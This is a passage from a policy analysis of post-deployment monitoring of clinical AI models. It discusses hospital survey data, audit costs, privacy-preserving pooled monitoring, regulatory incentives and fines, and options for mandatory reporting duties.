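| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? |
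| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

Distribution shift falls mainly under functionality. Participants' comments in this category were more about how to monitor than what to monitor. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale and whether anyone had recorded its initial performance. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and some declines in performance show up only in long-term records.

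Other problems affected all six kinds. Participants had no trusted standards for methods and tools, and they often couldn't see how outside suppliers' products used their data. Several mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring. One said that building it requires support from customers, who otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature.

These accounts are good evidence that people in different roles meet the same problems, but they don't show how common each problem is, how much it costs or which remedy works. The organisers invited the participants to two of the workshops and asked directly about gaps and barriers, so a long list was the likely result. The literature review doesn't always add independent support. On drift and missing correct answers, for example, Rao and colleagues rely partly on Dolin and colleagues, the same researchers who argue for making monitoring standard.

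### How many hospitals monitor

The best figures on monitoring come from a survey of American hospitals. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, about 58% of hospitals using machine learning monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after installation, and 79% did so for at least some. A systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, understates the extent of monitoring by citing the survey's 58.1% figure as the share that monitored any models.

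Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 62% said they monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Hospitals decided for themselves what counted as monitoring in the survey, so one that had looked at a model once after installation could have reported that it monitored that model.

Smaller studies suggest that systematic checks are less common. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covered eight British radiotherapy departments. Six were using AI, but only two reported an audit of how it worked in practice. In a Black Book Research survey of 230 American and European healthcare leaders (*Healthcare Machine Learning Hits Production Scale as Governance Falls Behind*, 2026), 76% said they monitored accuracy, but only 39% tracked calibration and 36% results for subgroups. Black Book is a market-research company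 and these are self-reports, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### What monitoring costs

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, the chief data scientist of Stanford's hospital says that auditing two models there took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. The figure appears to come from *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, in which clinicians supplied the correct answers for two models meant to support conversations about patients' future care. The audit found that one model tended to miss more Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other", a difference that an average would have hidden.

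*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals using AI did so for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes in a 2025 survey. If each purpose involves one model, and a yearly audit of each model takes 57.5 hours, as at Stanford, an average hospital using AI would need roughly 540 hours a year for audits, less than a third of a full-time job. This estimate leaves out software, repairs and any monitoring between audits, and generative tools may take longer to audit because someone has to read their outputs.

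For a large hospital system, this is a small expense. An independent hospital may find it harder to hire someone with the right skills than to pay for the hours. Staff time can be scarce even when the budget looks adequate. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that hospitals that treat monitoring as general IT overhead may not notice that it takes staff away from other services.

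Some useful checks take little effort. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed. Weekly counts, which don't require diagnoses, showed that two of the algorithms had stopped receiving images, one because the description of a type of scan had changed. But counts can't show whether an algorithm's outputs are correct, and Mayo keeps corrected outputs for only three of the 17. Even this well-resourced centre began monitoring in earnest only in 2024, more than four years after it released its first algorithm.

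A rule could require automatic checks for technical failures everywhere and reserve expensive audits for systems that can cause serious harm. Small hospitals could share an auditor. If each needed 540 hours, three hospitals would fill about one full-time job, or less if they used the same products.

### No agreed metric or threshold

Organisations don't agree on what validation means. In interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders, reported in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, some used the word for checking that a workflow was effective and others for assessing accuracy, bias and drift over time. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that robustness tests also differ in the changes they apply, the severity of those changes and the pass mark, which makes their results hard to compare. European standards that could resolve some of these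 differences are late.

Regulators could standardise what providers report without waiting for a universal threshold. Providers would state the model version, the number of cases with known outcomes and the number of errors of each type, overall and for each group. Anyone could then calculate sensitivity, worst-group accuracy or a margin of error from the same figures. Regulators could later set a common pass mark for uses where they can compare a system with current practice.

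This would work less well for generative AI, because reviewers can disagree about whether a summary contains an error. Providers would also have to publish the rules their reviewers used and how often two reviewers agreed.

### Private and scattered records

Comparing predictions with outcomes requires personal data. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies may not be able to legally share activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers can prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of an activity can identify someone. Monitoring by group adds the problem of finding out who belongs to which group.

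Hospitals can reduce these risks by analysing records locally. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. The X-rays stayed at each trust, and only aggregated results went to a central dashboard. The service tracked changes in the images, the tools' outputs and how often human readers accepted those outputs. At one trust, readers accepted the tools' outputs more often over three months, which could suggest growing over-reliance.

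The trial shows that the arrangement is technically possible, but it didn't measure falls in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the arrangement detects them. Each trust had only four readers, and some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform. Deleting data also conflicted with checking results. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the team extracted one trust's data too late, so it could report on changes in images and outputs only at the other. A rule on monitoring has to set a retention period long enough for outcomes to become known and for someone to check the analysis.

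For many purposes, hospitals need to share only counts. Suppose a hospital obtains the correct answer for one patient from a small group each week. After a quarter it has 13 cases, and a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. If 20 similar hospitals combine their counts of cases and errors, they have 260 cases and the margin falls to about six points. No patient record has to leave a hospital, although very small counts may still need protection. Hospitals could also ask about group membership only in the random sample of patients they use for monitoring. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so hospitals should report how many declined.

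When outcomes take too long to observe, Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as billing codes, or 30-day readmission instead of 90-day, but acknowledge that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time. A change in a hospital's billing practice could make its model seem to be failing, so the hospital should regularly compare the substitute with confirmed outcomes in a small sample.

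The split between provider and deployer is partly a legal problem, because the provider knows when the model changed, the hospital knows what happened to the patients, and the law may not require either to tell the other. *Hidden labor* cites interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum". The provider may also leave the market. During the radiotherapy study, several departments were replacing a tool for this reason.

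A law could require deployers to send counts by model version and group, and require providers to combine them, return the results and announce every version change. An independent body could keep a copy of the results and technical documents in case the provider closes.

### Reasons not to look for faults

A company that measures its system's performance may create evidence for a lawsuit or fine against it. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed mention legal exposure as a reason for secrecy. These accounts suggest that people in the field see a problem, but they include no measurements of how much monitoring it prevents.

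An invented example shows why the fear could be rational. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of developing a serious fault. Monitoring costs the provider €40,000 and finds any fault, which then costs €1 million in repairs and claims. Without monitoring, outsiders discover only one fault in ten, but each discovery costs the provider €3 million.

| | Provider monitors | Provider doesn't monitor |
|---|---|---|
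| Monitoring | €40,000 | €0 |
| Expected cost of faults | €200,000 | €60,000 |
| Total | €240,000 | €60,000 |

The provider saves €180,000 by not monitoring, while users bear the harm from undiscovered faults. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing the missing monitoring, the fine must exceed €720,000 to remove this advantage. That is well below the AI Act's maximum fine for breaches of provider duties, which Owotogbe and colleagues give as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

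Regulators could also reduce fines for providers that find, report and repair a fault promptly. If that lowered the cost of a discovered fault from €1 million to €400,000, the amount a provider saves by not knowing about the fault would fall to €60,000. The reduction should apply to regulatory fines but not to compensation for people the system has harmed. Providers that find a fault and leave it in place shouldn't qualify.

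### Checking the reports

Rao and colleagues cite a finding that many American agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. The FDA alone authorised 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025, and its staff could hardly examine every monitor in detail. If providers reported in a standard format, software could check whether each had collected enough cases to support its claims. Inspectors could then examine the original records of a random sample.

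Inspecting only a small sample of providers weakens the deterrent. If inspectors visit 40 of 800 providers a year, each has a 5% chance of a visit, and the fine in the example above would have to exceed €3.6 million. Inspecting the riskiest systems more often would help, as would a fee on sales that pays for more inspectors. Regulators also need a legal right to see the records, because a provider could otherwise send a favorable summary of bad data.

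Providers can also meet a target without making the system any safer. Participants in the NIST workshop raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people measure what is easy to measure. In a harmless example at the Mayo Clinic, staff noticed an unexpected jump in interactions with one algorithm's results and found that a new user had been opening them by mistake. If the clinic had set a target for use, these mistakes would have counted towards it.

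The best protection against a provider improving its result by choosing easy cases is for someone else to choose at least some of them. For AI that reports normal chest X-rays without a doctor, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the images the system has classified as normal. This would take radiologists' time, but it would reveal missed disease that nobody had complained about.

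### The dispute over mandates

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, commented in October on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The Chamber supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, but it wants duties to increase in proportion to risk. It argues that manufacturers will design around the category boundary instead of the actual risk if a small difference in how the FDA classifies a device brings much heavier duties.

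The Chamber also asks for tests of specific tasks instead of broad claims of "competency", and for standards that the FDA develops with industry. It accepts controls after release that suit the device's intended use, so it doesn't object to monitoring as such.

Its warning about sharp boundaries is sound, but it also recommends clear, objective criteria, which have to draw lines somewhere. A monitoring rule can make the jumps in requirements between risk levels smaller by varying the fall in accuracy that a provider must be able to detect. For a system with 90% accuracy, detecting a ten-point fall takes about 69 labelled cases, and detecting a three-point fall takes about 670. A regulator could choose any point in between, so a slightly riskier device would need only slightly more cases.

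Researchers who favour mandates argue that voluntary practice is inadequate. Dolin and colleagues warn that patients may be seriously harmed before clinicians notice a decline in performance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists monitoring after release among four critical gaps in American regulation. Kopanitsa found declines in all four systems at one organisation, which supports the concern but doesn't prove that a legal duty would have prevented the declines.

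Supporters of flexibility can point to progress without a general mandate. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. But while the share that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in larger systems, it fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Voluntary practice seems to be spreading mainly where hospitals already have resources, which is a good reason for a minimum duty.

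Requiring hospitals to monitor AI tools without helping them comply could harm patients, because a hospital that can't afford to comply may stop using a tool that benefits them. Neither supporters nor opponents of a monitoring duty offer a comparison of patients' outcomes under compulsory and voluntary monitoring, which would be the most useful evidence. A regulator could obtain it by introducing the duty in some regions before others.

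### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies already exist in some form. Awais and Rehman describe Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme that helps monitor how algorithms perform in practice. Shared registries like this can reveal a problem that affects many hospitals, but voluntary ones may mainly attract hospitals that already monitor well.

Common test data make products easier to compare. A study reported in Scientific American found huge differences in performance among six products. But if the data are public, developers can train on them, and any fixed set becomes outdated as conditions change. The organisation that runs the test should therefore keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

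Pooled services could do the monitoring for hospitals without specialists. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* recommends regional networks to support small hospitals, and the British trial shows that such a service needn't collect patients' records centrally.

| Remedy | Obstacle it eases most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty without a threshold | No agreed pass mark | Bad results have no automatic consequence |
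| Shared registry | Scattered data | Voluntary members may be unrepresentative |
| Public test data | Products that are hard to compare | Developers can train on the data |
| Pooled monitoring service | Costs for small hospitals | A local fault can disappear in the average |
| Duties that tighten with risk | Excessive burdens on low-risk uses | Providers may understate the risk |

A reporting duty is the best place to start, because it doesn't require a common threshold and would produce the data needed to set one. Its serious weakness is that a provider could report 60% accuracy for a small group every year and change nothing. The duty should therefore include a date by which the regulator must set minimum levels for the most dangerous uses. Until then, a provider that reports a substantial decline should have to explain publicly how it will respond.

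Small hospitals should be able to meet the duty through a pooled service that reports each hospital's results separately. Providers could pay for it through a charge on each sale.
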